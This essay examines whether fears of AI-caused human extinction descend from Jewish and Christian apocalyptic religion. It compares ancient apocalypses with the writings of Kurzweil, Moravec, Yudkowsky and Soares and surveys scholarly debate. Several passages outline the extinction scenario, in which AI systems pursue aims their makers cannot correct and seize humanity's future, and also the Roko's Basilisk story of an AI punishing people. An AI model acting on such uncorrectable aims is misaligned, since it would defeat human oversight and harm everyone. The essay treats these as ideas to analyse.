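# Do fears of AI extinction come from Western apocalyptic religion?

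## The claim that AI extinction fears are a Western religious inheritance

For more than a decade, philosophers and computer scientists have warned that artificial intelligence more capable than people could wipe out humanity. Some scholars and commentators reply that this warning retells the Jewish and Christian story of the end of the world in technical language. They say this is why it frightens Europeans and North Americans more than people in Asia, whose Hindu, Buddhist, Confucian and Daoist traditions, they say, have no such story. The view appears in academic work on religion, an investor's essay and magazine articles about Asian philosophy, and the people who hold it do not all mean the same thing by it.

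The claim was discussed publicly in September 2026. Early that month Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, resigned with a series of posts. *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026) quotes the most widely shared line, in which Coxon said that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), backed Coxon and put the odds above ten per cent. Later that month the Religion Media Centre, a British organisation that briefs journalists on religion, held a debate on what faith can offer in response to such warnings. *Artificial Intelligence and the Human Future* (Bowring, 2026) advertised the debate by referring to claims that AI could kill off humanity within the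 decade "through viruses or collapsing infrastructure". The main speakers were Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, and Steven Croft, the former Bishop of Oxford.

The fullest account of what they said is The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026). Singler set aside the question of whether AI is dangerous and focused on how people describe the danger. She said that stories in which AI escapes human control and destroys humanity, or a superintelligence turns humans into a new kind of being, follow the pattern of much older stories about apocalypse and salvation. Her example was the Rapture, the belief, prominent in American theology, that God will lift chosen people up to himself at the end of the world. She compared it to the technological singularity, when believers expect machine intelligence to surpass ours and people to upload their minds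 or merge with AI. In both, people escape the limits of the body, rescued by God in the Rapture and by superintelligence in the singularity. Singler added that talk about AI rarely stops at destruction, and that a new social order follows, as a new age follows the old one in religious apocalypses.

The Rapture example is a good one, but it compares one hope of rescue with another. A warning that everybody will die offers no rescue, so the parallel fits hopes for AI better than fears of it. Singler herself applied the comparison widely, discussing the investor Peter Thiel and a mindset that treats regulation, or any worry about the environment, as an obstruction to progress. The Centre's own news bulletin, *Religion news 25 September 2026* (Peacock, 2026), carried a headline describing resistance to the acceleration of AI as "linked to religious ideas of the apocalypse". Anyone who read only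 that headline would think the link to religion applied only to people worried about AI.

Croft replied that apocalyptic language does not make the dangers unreal. He said politicians have failed to take warnings about AI seriously for ten years, while companies and governments have put the technology into warfare, healthcare and education faster than anyone could debate it. Even the companies, he said, keep having to revise their forecasts. Most of these examples concern harm that AI does now or could do soon, whether or not extinction is possible, so they are a reason not to dismiss AI as science fiction but do not show that the worst forecast is right. Croft had gone further on that point in July, in a speech published by the Diocese of Oxford as *Bishop's last speech in House of Lords*. He told peers that every exercise in scenario planning he had read "identifies growing existential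 risk" and asked where the brakes were. His Christian sources in that speech were the psalms that call God a rock and the Rule of Benedict, the monastic code that prizes stability, and he used nothing from the Book of Revelation.

Strictly speaking, Singler and Croft did not contradict each other, because a person can accept every parallel Singler drew and still agree with Croft about the brakes.

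### What the words mean

Much of the confusion in this argument comes from three terms that sound interchangeable. Eschatology is a religion's teaching about the final fate of the world, humanity or the soul. An apocalypse, in the strict sense, is a text that reveals how God will end the present order and start a new one, though in everyday use the word means any catastrophic end of the world. A millenarian movement expects a perfected order on earth to replace the present one soon.

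Human extinction is the permanent end of the species. An existential risk is a risk of extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. People also use the phrase loosely, as Croft did in the same July speech when he spoke of "existential risks to mental health, our climate, cohesion, truth". Listeners who take "existential" in the loose sense will come away with a different idea of how alarmed the speaker is than those who take it in the technical sense.

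According to the AI extinction narrative, companies will sooner or later build systems that outdo people at nearly every task, including designing still better systems. Those systems will have aims that their makers did not intend and can no longer correct. Humanity will lose control of its future and die out, because the systems will act against people or use up what people need to live.

The narrative long predates Coxon's posts. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball points to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

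### The contrast between East and West

Singler and Croft made their arguments about the West. The version of the claim that includes Asia comes mostly from other writers, who are more careful and differ more from one another than a quick summary suggests.

In *How Confucianism could put fear about Artificial Intelligence to bed*, Cassauwers names "Christian apocalyptic thinking" as one of four Western peculiarities that "might explain" the West's obsession with both technological apocalypse and its opposite, techno-utopianism. The other three are individualism, the warlike use of technology, and a sharp division between body and soul.

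Cassauwers bases the Asian side of his comparison on ideas about what counts as a person. A philosopher he cites argues that in Confucianism one has to achieve personhood through ethical conduct, and that a robot in an ethically relevant role could qualify. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori argued in the 1970s that a robot could in principle reach enlightenment, as Buddhists hope to. Jordi Vallverdú, a philosopher in Barcelona, told Cassauwers that Westerners tend to consider only humans true beings, while Easterners more often see devices as similar to humans. These ideas bear on whether people will accept a robot as a companion, but not on whether Buddhists or Confucians tell stories about the end of the world. Someone could happily share a house with a robot and still think that building a superintelligence is a terrible idea.

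Bing Song, who directs the Berggruen Institute China Center, compares Eastern and Western attitudes without blaming Christianity. In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, she reports "much less panic in the East than in the West" about existential risk from AI. She tentatively attributes this to Chinese thought, which in her reading does not place humans above the rest of nature, expects constant change and puts self-cultivation first. She also briefly mentions that many Chinese philosophers are not convinced that machine intelligence will exceed ours. That alone might explain much of the calm, since people who don't expect superintelligence have no reason to fear it, whatever their religious background. They may change their minds as the machines improve.

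In Asia Times, Jan Krikke, a former Japan correspondent who writes on East and West, contrasts Chinese "pragmatism" with Western "paranoia". He says that Chinese thinkers have long seen intelligence as continuous with nature and so do not treat it as a rival. He also says that Chinese policymakers ask how to fit AI to social stability and productivity, while Western thinkers ask whether it should exist at all. But he traces the Western alarm to "Promethean guilt", the sense, running since the Enlightenment from *Frankenstein* to the Manhattan Project, that invention without restraint ends in disaster. Prometheus is a Greek figure, and the Christian apocalypse plays no part in his account. Krikke also attributes the Chinese calm only partly to tradition. He emphasises centralised oversight and confidence that the institutions that managed industrialisation can manage AI too, and people could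 have that confidence in any state that had recently grown rich under close direction.

Each of the three presents part of the view. Only Cassauwers mentions Christian end-time belief, and none compares Asian teachings about the end of the world with Western ones.

### Four claims, not one

The full view is something a reader assembles from these pieces. Taken apart, it makes four claims:

1. (The descent claim) Warnings of human extinction by AI descend from Western eschatology.
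2. (The absence claim) Asian traditions have no equivalent.
3. (The influence claim) The religious tradition people live in shapes how they judge AI.
4. (The dismissal claim) This origin weakens the case that AI could end humanity.

The dismissal claim depends most on the others. If the fear did not come from Western eschatology, it has no suspect origin to hold against it, so the dismissal claim fails if the descent claim does. But the descent claim is about history, and even if it is true, it does not establish the dismissal claim without a further premise, roughly that beliefs with this sort of ancestry are poor guides to what will happen.

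The religious explanation for why Asia is calmer about AI depends on a different pair of claims. Asian traditions must lack end-time stories (the absence claim), and that lack must affect what people think about machines (the influence claim).

None of the four claims guarantees the next. Even if the descent claim is true, and Christian habits of thought passed into AI research through writers brought up on them, Buddhists or Hindus might have end-time stories of their own that never reached anyone in California. The absence claim would then be false, and the calm would need some other explanation. Even if Asian traditions lack such stories, people in Seoul or Delhi may judge AI by their job prospects, their trust in the government or the films they have seen, in which case the influence claim fails. And even if the influence claim is true, it does not support the dismissal claim, because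 somebody raised on the Book of Revelation may be quicker than others to believe in a catastrophe and still be right about this one.

If tradition shapes how people judge AI, it shapes confidence as much as fear. A critic who discounts Western fear because culture produced it should discount Chinese confidence for the same reason, and would then have to judge the risk on the technical arguments.

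The claims also call for different kinds of evidence. Similarity, which is most of what Singler offered in the debate, does not establish descent. Two stories may match because one borrowed from the other, because both borrowed from a third, or because there are only so many ways to tell a story about the end of the world. To show descent, a historian has to find the people who carried the idea from one to the other. The absence claim is about Asian texts and movements, and one substantial counterexample would damage it. Surveys and experiments bear on the influence claim. The dismissal claim is a philosophical question that history alone cannot answer.

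### Who makes the argument, and what for

Scholars of religion have mostly made the comparison to explain how people talk about AI. Robert Geraci, who compared the hopes of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with Jewish and Christian apocalypses, started much of this work. In a February 2026 piece for the Social Science Research Council, Ruby Thelot argued that AI narratives, like many Judaeo-Christian texts about the end of the world, treat upheaval as necessary for reaching a new Eden. The historian Thomas Moynihan had called the comparison trite two years earlier, in an essay excerpted in *The Christian resonance of AI Apocalypse* (2024). He also noted that campaigners for AI safety and people who want to speed up AI both believe in a coming threshold beyond which everything recognisably human may dissolve.

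Many of these scholars never argue that the fears should be dismissed, and Singler is the clearest example. In her account, a prophecy of doom is a moral criticism of how people are behaving now, and a story about AI doom can be a similar criticism of how people build and use technology. That is a reason to listen to such stories. She places herself somewhere between the extremes of hope and despair, at a point that shifts with the issue. She also criticises the East–West contrast. In an interview with Brickell, in *Why AI Can't Escape Religion*, she complained that people set a supposedly rational, secular West against the "animism" of other cultures in very broad strokes, and overlook the animism of the West.

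Critics of the extinction warnings use the religious comparison for a different purpose. The best-known example is a June 2023 essay by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, published by his firm, a16z. Andreessen divides the people who call for AI regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the cause, and "Bootleggers", who stand to profit from the rules, a pairing that goes back to American Prohibition. He concedes that "it isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives", and promises to consider the arguments on their merits. Yet in the same essay, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported, he places the people he calls doomers in "apocalypse cults" and describes their views as non-scientific. The charge that their views are unscientific would be a real objection if he could support it, but the cult label adds only a claim about where those views came from.

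The science writer Philip Ball makes a similar argument against the warnings without invoking religion. He holds that the real counter-argument concerns "the framing" and has little to do with numbers or probabilities, and he blames the AI industry for exploiting a long history of stories about intelligent machines. His argument has the same form as the dismissal claim, with Silicon Valley rather than the Church as the source of the fear, and it depends on the same missing premise.

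The religious comparison has also been used against AI optimists. In *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, Kahn (2026) applies it to the people building AI. Kahn heard Elon Musk predict that money will not matter in 2036 and decided that this was an eschatological vision, not an economic forecast. Judging by the title, Kahn thinks the danger is real.

Writers on Asian ethics use the contrast in a third way, to make recommendations. Cassauwers says it is time for the West to turn to the East for answers. Krikke wants to combine the ethical vigilance of the West with the "systemic foresight" of China, and thinks each is incomplete alone. Song asks people everywhere to give up zero-sum competition and become more compassionate, arguing that humans who do not examine themselves will not build morally sound machines. These recommendations could be good even if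 fears of AI extinction did not come from Western religion. Song never claims that they did, so her recommendation doesn't depend on it.

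## Likenesses between AI futures and Jewish and Christian apocalypses

The claim that fears of AI extinction descend from apocalyptic religion starts from a resemblance between the two. Most people who notice it have only a vague memory of the Book of Revelation in mind, and the ancient texts are stranger and more specific. A Roman army destroyed Jerusalem and its temple in 70 CE, and within a few decades two Jewish writers responded with the books that scholars call 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch. They set their books after an earlier disaster, the Babylonian conquest of the city in the sixth century BCE, and wrote under the names of men linked with it, Ezra the scribe and Baruch, the prophet Jeremiah's secretary. At about the same time, a Christian called John wrote Revelation on the island of Patmos for seven churches in what is now western Turkey.

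In 4 Ezra, Ezra asks why God lets Babylon prosper while his own people suffer. He learns that God made two ages, and that the present one has grown old and the next will put things right. First the Messiah will reign for four hundred years. Then the Messiah and every living person will die, and the world will return to its original silence for seven days, until God raises the dead and judges them. In 2 Baruch, Baruch asks what the dead will look like. God replies that they will rise just as they were, so that the living can recognise them, and that the righteous will then take on the splendour of angels. In Revelation, John pictures Rome as a beast and as a woman named Babylon. Christ defeats the beast and reigns with his martyrs for a thousand years. Satan then rebels one last time and loses, God judges the dead, and a new heaven and earth replace the old.

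Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, summarizes Jewish and Christian apocalypses in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010). In these texts, evil forces rule the present and make good people suffer, but God intends to defeat them soon and set up a kingdom free of evil. Because sin taints human beings as they are, they will receive glorified, angelic bodies in which to live there forever. God has decided all of this in advance.

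The apocalyptic pattern comes from western Asia. Judea and Anatolia count as "Western" only because European churches adopted the texts written there, so "the East" in arguments about AI really refers to South and East Asia. Some historians trace the pattern further east, to Zoroastrianism, the ancient religion of Iran, which teaches that the good god Ahura Mazda will finally defeat evil, raise the dead and renew the world. Persian kings ruled Judea for about two centuries, so Jewish writers could have learned of these beliefs. Other historians doubt that they borrowed them. The fullest surviving Zoroastrian accounts of the end of the world were written around the ninth century CE, long after Revelation, and some of the borrowing could have gone the other way.

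### Moravec, Kurzweil and the hope of uploading

Geraci's *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings to live in it. He developed the comparison with AI in a 2010 book of the same name. Geraci and Robinson's *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (2019) restated it as a numbered list that also includes dualism, and added a history in two stages. The modern side of the comparison rests mainly on four popular science books: Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

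In Geraci's reading, Moravec and Kurzweil divide the world into a good half of mind, machines and software and a bad half of bodies and biology. The ancient writers felt like strangers in a world that their oppressors ran, while Moravec and Kurzweil feel like strangers in their own bodies, because people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades of thinking. Moravec considered the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of personal death.

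In Moravec's and Kurzweil's accounts, evolution guarantees rescue, as God does in the ancient texts. Moravec argues from Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil argues from his Law of Accelerating Returns, which holds that orderly systems, including human culture, grow exponentially. Around the time of the singularity, engineers learn to copy a human mind into a machine. The copies live for ever, at first in robot bodies and later without them, since in a virtual environment, Kurzweil writes, "a virtual body will do just fine". Powerful enough machines can also bring back the dead by simulating them. This counts as resurrection only if a person is a pattern in the brain rather than a particular body, as both men believe. Finally, intelligence spreads through the cosmos and makes it think. Moravec calls this the Mind Fire,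 and Kurzweil describes the universe as waking up.

Geraci also finds a parallel in the order of events. In Revelation, Christ reigns on earth for a thousand years before God replaces the earth. Moravec expects intelligent machines to give people a "comfortable tribalism", something like the Garden of Eden, before uploading makes biological life obsolete.

AI futures closely resemble Jewish and Christian apocalypses in promising a new world and the raising of the dead, but their dualism is less similar. 4 Ezra divides history into a bad age and a good one, and people have bodies in both. Baruch's dead come back recognisable, and Paul told the Corinthians that their bodies would change, not that they would be left behind. The idea that a mind is better off without a body is closer to Plato. Noreen Herzfeld, a scholar of religion and computing whose work Geraci and Robinson summarise, made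 the related objection that hopes for a posthuman future conflict with most of what Christianity promises.

Geraci concedes that nobody studying ancient Christianity could have predicted that people would want to upload their minds into robots. He thinks the connection is clear in hindsight, but almost any hope of a better life after this one will seem to come from Revelation to somebody who knows Revelation well. The AI writers also differ from one another. The roboticist Kevin Warwick expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies, and David Levy, another author on Geraci's list, never quite explains whether people will upload their minds at all.

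Nearly all of Geraci's evidence for the spread of these ideas concerns hope. He surveyed enthusiasts through robotics websites and found that 30 per cent of respondents had read at least one of the books. He describes US government conferences at which speakers promised that technology would transform the human body, and Singularity University, founded on Kurzweil's ideas at a NASA site in California with money from Google. Geraci thinks even gloomy fiction promotes these hopes. In one Charles Stross novel, selfish machines use uploaded human minds as currency, and Geraci comments that such authors make the ideas familiar and comfortable for readers. He comes closest to discussing fear in an earlier article on fiction, *Robots and the Sacred in Science and Science Fiction* (2007), where he observes that people in these stories are both afraid of intelligent machines and attracted to them.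 The theologian Rudolf Otto thought this mixture typical of encounters with the holy, but his theory covers religious experience in general, so it provides no evidence about the Christian apocalypse in particular.

### The extinction narrative beside the same features

Yudkowsky and Soares give the best-known statement of the AI extinction narrative. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their core warning is that if anybody builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The table compares their account with the two others.

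| Feature | 4 Ezra, 2 Baruch and Revelation | Moravec and Kurzweil | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil rules and the good suffer | Bodies fail and minds learn slowly | Companies race to build something they cannot control |
| When the end comes | Soon | Within decades | Plausibly within years |
| Who sees it coming | A visionary and his readers | People who follow the trends in computing | A minority trying to convince everybody |
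| What settles the outcome | God's plan | Evolution and exponential progress | Human decisions, still open |
| Judgement | Reward for the righteous, punishment for the wicked | None | None |
| Who comes through | The righteous, in angelic bodies | Minds, as software | Nobody |
| What follows | A new heaven and earth | A universe that thinks | Nothing for people |

The closest likenesses are in the rows on timing and on who sees the danger coming. Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, writes that "time is plausibly short" and that society won't stop a suicidal race if it doesn't know that one is under way. Yudkowsky told a reporter that "someone, at some point, just has to say what's actually happening" (Albergotti 2025, *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*). This sounds like a prophet, but also like a doctor who has noticed an outbreak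 early or an engineer worried about a dam. Anyone who gives an early warning believes that the danger is close and that most people have missed it, whether or not the warning has religious roots.

Even here the likeness is only partial. In 4 Ezra, God tells Ezra to publish twenty-four books for everyone and to keep seventy for the wise. Soares wants no secret teaching, and objects to colleagues who talk to politicians about lesser dangers because they think extinction sounds too wild. He also takes his sense of urgency from his opponents, which apocalyptic writers don't usually do. He reports that the heads of AI companies expect systems that outperform human researchers within one to four years, says he hopes they are wrong, and adds only that nobody knows them to be wrong.

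The AI extinction narrative lacks the judgement, survivors and plan found in Jewish and Christian apocalypses. Nobody sorts the good from the wicked, and people who warned about AI die with the people who built it. No remnant survives to inherit anything. The closest ancient match is 4 Ezra, in which every human being is dead for a week until God intervenes. Extinction is a different idea from an apocalypse because it is permanent.

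AI extinction stories lack a divine plan, and this difference matters more than it may seem to. *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (2025) contrasts Western fear of superintelligence with Islamic teaching about the Mahdi, the guide who will restore justice, and the Dajjal, the great deceiver. Both have immense power, but believers place their coming within divine wisdom and human moral responsibility, so they don't see it as a threat to human existence. The paper presents Islam as an alternative to the Western picture, but Islamic eschatology belongs to the same family as the Jewish and Christian kind. If it can soften dread of a powerful new being, having an apocalypse in one's tradition doesn't by itself make people afraid of AI. It may make them less afraid, by promising that God is in control.

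Yudkowsky and Soares's warning of extinction is conditional. Their title starts with "if", and in *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares describes "a glimmer of hope" that humanity will change course in time. The obvious counter-example is an essay that Yudkowsky published on 1 April 2022, partly in the guise of an April Fool's joke, which is about as fatalistic as the extinction narrative gets. Kraus (2025) recalls it in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. The essay announced a new strategy of "death with dignity", on the grounds that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem or even try very hard. Still, this fatalism rests on a low opinion of what people will do, which they could prove wrong, and three years later Yudkowsky was asking the public to do so. A biblical model for this kind of warning is Jonah, who tells the people of Nineveh that their city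 will fall and then watches God spare it because they repent. Biblical scholars commonly distinguish such prophecy, where the outcome depends on the hearers, from apocalypse, where it doesn't.

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, fits AI to six steps of a typical millenarian plot, from a soiled world through prophecy, tribulation and mortal danger to rescue and utopia. Superintelligence is the Antichrist, a deceiver who only seems kind. The researchers who might align it are the saviours, and a wealthy few who can afford the technology enter the new kingdom. AI fits the plot well because Thelot takes the prophecy and the utopia from optimists and the mortal danger from pessimists. Some people do believe that AI will bring either paradise or extinction, depending on whether researchers solve alignment. The plot suits their view, except that either outcome would fall on everyone alike rather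 than dividing the saved from the damned. It does not suit the view of Yudkowsky and Soares. Thelot stresses most that the catastrophe has to come before paradise, but they think the catastrophe is avoidable and would not lead to paradise.

### Hope, despair and race

Singler, the anthropologist from the September debate, looks at the people who have these hopes and fears. According to Geraci and Robinson, she argues that anxiety is at the root of both in apocalyptic visions of AI. Her example of hope was a two-day conference that a philosophical society held at a British university, where speakers wanted technology to phase out suffering and imagined a future humanity that had left Earth and perhaps changed its form. She interpreted this optimism, like prophecies of doom, as a criticism of the present.

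Her example of despair came from LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded to improve human reasoning. In 2010 a member called Roko argued that a superintelligence devoted to ending suffering would want to exist as early as possible. It would therefore have a reason to punish anyone who had known it might exist but had not helped build it, if necessary by simulating them after their deaths and tormenting the copies forever. By this reasoning, hearing the argument put a person at risk, so members named it Roko's Basilisk, after the monster that kills people who see it. Yudkowsky banned the topic, writing that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers. Other members compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God in case he exists, or recalled hearing something similar in Sunday school.

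In the Basilisk story, unlike the extinction narrative, an AI judges people, sparing those who served it and sending the rest to hell. This looks more like a Christian inheritance than any other AI story. But the Basilisk's victims have to go on existing to be punished forever, and the leading exponent of the extinction narrative tried to suppress the story. Its resemblance to Christianity is therefore weak evidence about the origins of the fear that everyone will simply die.

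Singler also offers an explanation that doesn't depend on Christianity. The anthropologist Mary Douglas explained taboos about dirt as a reaction to "matter out of place". Singler adapts her phrase and suggests that AI disturbs people because it is "mind out of place", a mind where they expected none. If so, similar fears should appear wherever people distinguish things that think from things that don't, though that distinction varies from place to place.

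Syed Mustafa Ali, who teaches computing at the Open University in Britain, thinks Geraci's comparison leaves out the main thing, which is race. Ali (2019), in *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk”*, objects that Geraci writes about "our" religious concerns as if everybody shared them, and says he found only two references to race in the works by Geraci that he consulted. Ali argues that religion and race developed together. Medieval Christians defined themselves against Muslims, and Europeans later drew a line between full human beings and the peoples they colonised. In his view, transhumanists now redraw that line, so that people once treated as subhuman count as merely human while white Westerners become transhuman. Ali connects this to what he calls White Crisis, white people's anxiety when others challenge their dominance, and suggests that talk of existential risk is a strategy,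 perhaps only a rhetorical one, for keeping that dominance.

Ali also discusses Joachim of Fiore, whom Geraci omits. Joachim, a twelfth-century monk in southern Italy, divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit, with the last still to come. He identified Saladin, the Muslim ruler who took Jerusalem from the crusaders, as an Antichrist figure. Christopher Columbus held Joachim's views and hoped to free Jerusalem himself. Several historians of technology and ideas count Joachim among the ancestors of the modern belief in progress, and Ali asks how Geraci could write a genealogy of Apocalyptic AI without him.

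Ali is right that Geraci's "we" is narrow, and Joachim belongs in the history. His account of motive is harder to accept for extinction than for transhumanism. A plan to upgrade some people and leave others behind might well preserve a hierarchy, but a catastrophe that kills everybody would not. Ali could reply that the warning still serves a political purpose, because it gives a small, mostly white group the role of humanity's guardians. He mentions a 2017 article in the British edition of *Wired* on the people working to save the world, illustrated with a photograph of six white Europeans. That is a fair criticism of who gets to speak, but it doesn't explain why those six were worried. Ali himself writes that White Crisis contributes to the transhumanist project but is not its only source.

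### What a likeness can prove

Philosophers debated whether the idea of progress came from religion long before anyone asked the same about fears of AI. In *Meaning in History* (1949), the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that modern philosophies of history, including Hegel's, are biblical expectation with God removed. He thought ancient Greeks mostly saw time as a cycle, while Jews and Christians saw history as directed by providence towards a final purpose. His claim that modern thinkers kept the belief in a final purpose but gave up the belief in providence is known as the secularization thesis. The jurist Carl Schmitt had proposed a political version in *Political Theology* (1922), writing that "all significant concepts of the modern theory of the state" are secularized theological ones. He compared a sovereign suspending the law in an emergency to God suspending the laws of nature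 with a miracle.

If Löwith is right, anyone who thinks history is heading toward one decisive event, good or bad, is thinking in a Christian way, even if they have never read the Bible. That would make it easy to argue that fears of AI extinction descend from Western apocalyptic religion.

Hans Blumenberg, another German philosopher, disputed this in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966). In eschatology, he argued, an event breaks into history from outside, whereas a believer in progress extends into the future something already visible in the present. He traced the belief in progress to sources of its own, such as astronomy, where each generation improved on the measurements of the last. He thought modern theories often sound religious because Christianity had taught people to ask very large questions, above all what history as a whole is for. When Christian answers lost their authority,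 the questions remained, and modern thinkers felt obliged to answer them, often with ideas that were not meant for such large questions. In this process, which Blumenberg called reoccupation, modern ideas take the place of Christian answers without being derived from them.

Blumenberg's distinction, applied to AI, separates the question from the answer. Perhaps only people from a culture shaped by Christianity would ask so urgently how the human story ends. But an engineer who answers "with a machine we can't control" may still have reached that answer by reasoning about machines. Kurzweil predicts the singularity by extending curves, so by Blumenberg's standard he looks like a believer in progress, at least until the curve turns upwards so steeply that nothing afterwards resembles what came before. The singularity is then close to an event from outside history.

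In *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines* (2023), the philosopher of technology Yuk Hui cites Löwith to explain why modern people so readily imagine the end times. Drawing on Blumenberg, he then argues that the eschatological picture of AI hides what is new about the machines, just as calling modernity a disguised theology hides what was new about modernity. For Hui, the novelty is feedback. A modern machine uses its own results to correct itself, while a clock passes motion from one gear to the next and stops when one fails. He thinks much of the fear comes from people who have lost their place at the centre of production, and from an industry that keeps announcing which jobs it will replace. In his view, enthusiasts and pessimists both end up projecting an apocalyptic end.

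When Hui called the singularity a "myth" in his June 2023 essay, he was judging the systems of that year. His main point doesn't depend on that judgement, since an inherited picture can get in the way of understanding a technology whatever the technology can do. Hui also says that climate collapse, like robot revolt, feeds the apocalyptic imagination, yet he thinks fighting climate change should be our top priority. So he evidently agrees with Croft that describing a danger in apocalyptic language doesn't make it unreal.

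### Tests for descent

Blumenberg complained that people who spoke of secularization rarely accepted the burden of proof, which in his view included showing that an identifiable piece of Christian property had actually changed hands. To meet that demand here, a historian needs to trace the people or books that carried ideas from religious apocalypses to AI futures. The two should also share features unlikely to have been invented independently, and no other source should explain those features better. Teachers who suspect copying likewise look for shared odd mistakes, since pupils can reach the same right answers on their own.

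Some of the religious influence on Moravec and Kurzweil is easy to see. Both grew up in societies full of Christian ideas, and Kurzweil calls his work a "spiritual quest" and has written that we need a new religion. Geraci observes that nearly all these authors reject the God of the Bible but use themes of salvation, which give their books cultural authority. Joachim may also have influenced them indirectly. Writers have proposed intermediaries across the eight centuries between Joachim and Kurzweil, but nobody has shown that Kurzweil took his scheme from any of them. Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, which can be grouped to match Joachim's three ages, but this is weak evidence of influence because any six stages can be grouped into three.

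The oddest shared feature is the resurrection of the dead. A forecast of computing power doesn't require it, and a writer who had never heard of a general resurrection might not have thought to include one. But the idea could also come from grief, since people everywhere miss their dead, and Kurzweil has often spoken of wanting to recreate his father. The two-stage history is weaker evidence than Geraci supposes, because there are technical grounds for expecting machines to do our work before they can copy our brains. Overall, the hope of uploading does fairly well on the tests, but this is far from proof that it came from apocalyptic religion.

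The extinction narrative shares fewer of the unusual features of these apocalypses, since it lacks judgement, a saved remnant and a divine plan. But there is a route by which apocalyptic ideas could have reached it. According to SuperSummary, Yudkowsky set out in 2000 to build a superintelligence himself, realised by 2001 that it might not act in humanity's interests, and by 2003 had understood how hard it would be to make sure that it did. So one of the chief pessimists began as an optimist, and if Geraci is right about where the optimism came from, some of it may have carried over into the pessimism. Yudkowsky still expected a superintelligence that decides everything, but he changed his view of whether it would be kind, and his reasons concerned how hard it is to give a machine the right aims.

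Yudkowsky's upbringing is weaker evidence of a religious source for his ideas about AI than it may seem. He grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family and has written about rejecting its beliefs. Those beliefs would have included the coming of the Messiah and the resurrection of the dead, but not the disappearance of humanity. He would not have been taught 4 Ezra or 2 Baruch, which Judaism left out of its Bible and Christian copyists preserved. Singler cites a 2016 survey of members of his forum in which 84.2 per cent of those who answered the question held no religious views, although only 29.9 per cent came from families without any religion. Most had probably met religious stories about the end of the world at home, but so had most people who never worried about AI.

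Opponents of AI regulation can also use explicitly Christian language. A hostile review in New Statesman (2025), which accuses the debate of straying into eschatology, notes that Peter Thiel was an early funder of Yudkowsky's institute. Thiel has since said that "regulating AI hastens the antichrist", using a literal apocalypse to argue against the restrictions that Yudkowsky wants.

Science fiction is the best-documented channel. Moravec first published on mind uploading in 1978 in *Analog*, a science fiction magazine. Geraci and Robinson note that the statistician Irving Good advised readers to take science fiction seriously in the 1966 paper that described an "intelligence explosion". *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that fiction fundamentally shapes our expectations of AI. Critics of AI risk disagree, however, about where the fear comes from. *Why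 They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning. Two speakers traced the fear to fiction and culture, one to male status anxiety, and one likened the whole discourse to a new religion. The last based the comparison on the complaint that believers in AI risk invent a mechanism when asked for one, which would be just as serious if their fear had no religious source.

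Some of the most influential stories about machines destroying humanity drew on the Bible, so fiction is not a wholly separate source from religion. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", the robots kill every human being except an old builder named Alquist, who in the last scene sends a robot couple into the world as a new Adam and Eve. A writer who borrowed the killing but left out the couple would have dropped the most religious part of the story. Anyone who wants to derive the whole extinction narrative from scripture therefore has to explain where the ending with no survivors came from. One possible source is the study of fossils, from which people had begun to work out that a species could vanish for good.

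## Why human extinction is a different idea from the end of the world

By 1800 the French naturalist Georges Cuvier had identified twenty-three animal species that had died out in prehistoric times. Thomas Moynihan, the historian who finds the usual comparison between AI and the apocalypse trite, thinks that discoveries like Cuvier's gave people an idea no religion had given them, that humanity could disappear for good while the physical universe carried on. In *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020), a timeline adapted from his book *X-Risk*, Moynihan argues that people have probably prophesied the end of the world for as long as they have told stories, but that they grasped the possibility of human extinction only in the last few centuries.

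In an apocalypse, the ending gives meaning to everything that came before it. God judges the living and the dead, people get what they deserve, and their suffering turns out to have had a point. Extinction would not give the past any such meaning. Tom Moynihan summarized the difference in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities*: "apocalypse secures a sense of an ending, whereas extinction anticipates the ending of sense." If a plague killed everybody, for example, the planets would go on circling the Sun for billions of years, and nobody would be there to draw a lesson from it.

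Moynihan also says that nothing is really at stake in an apocalypse, because God will sort good souls from bad whatever anyone does. A believer afraid of hell would disagree, but even that believer does not think human wickedness could make goodness lose in the end. On the modern idea of extinction, goodness could lose permanently. Moynihan has since retreated from his book's suggestion that a universe without people would contain no value at all. Animals could still suffer and enjoy themselves, but they could not set out to make the world better, and he now thinks this ability is what would disappear with us.

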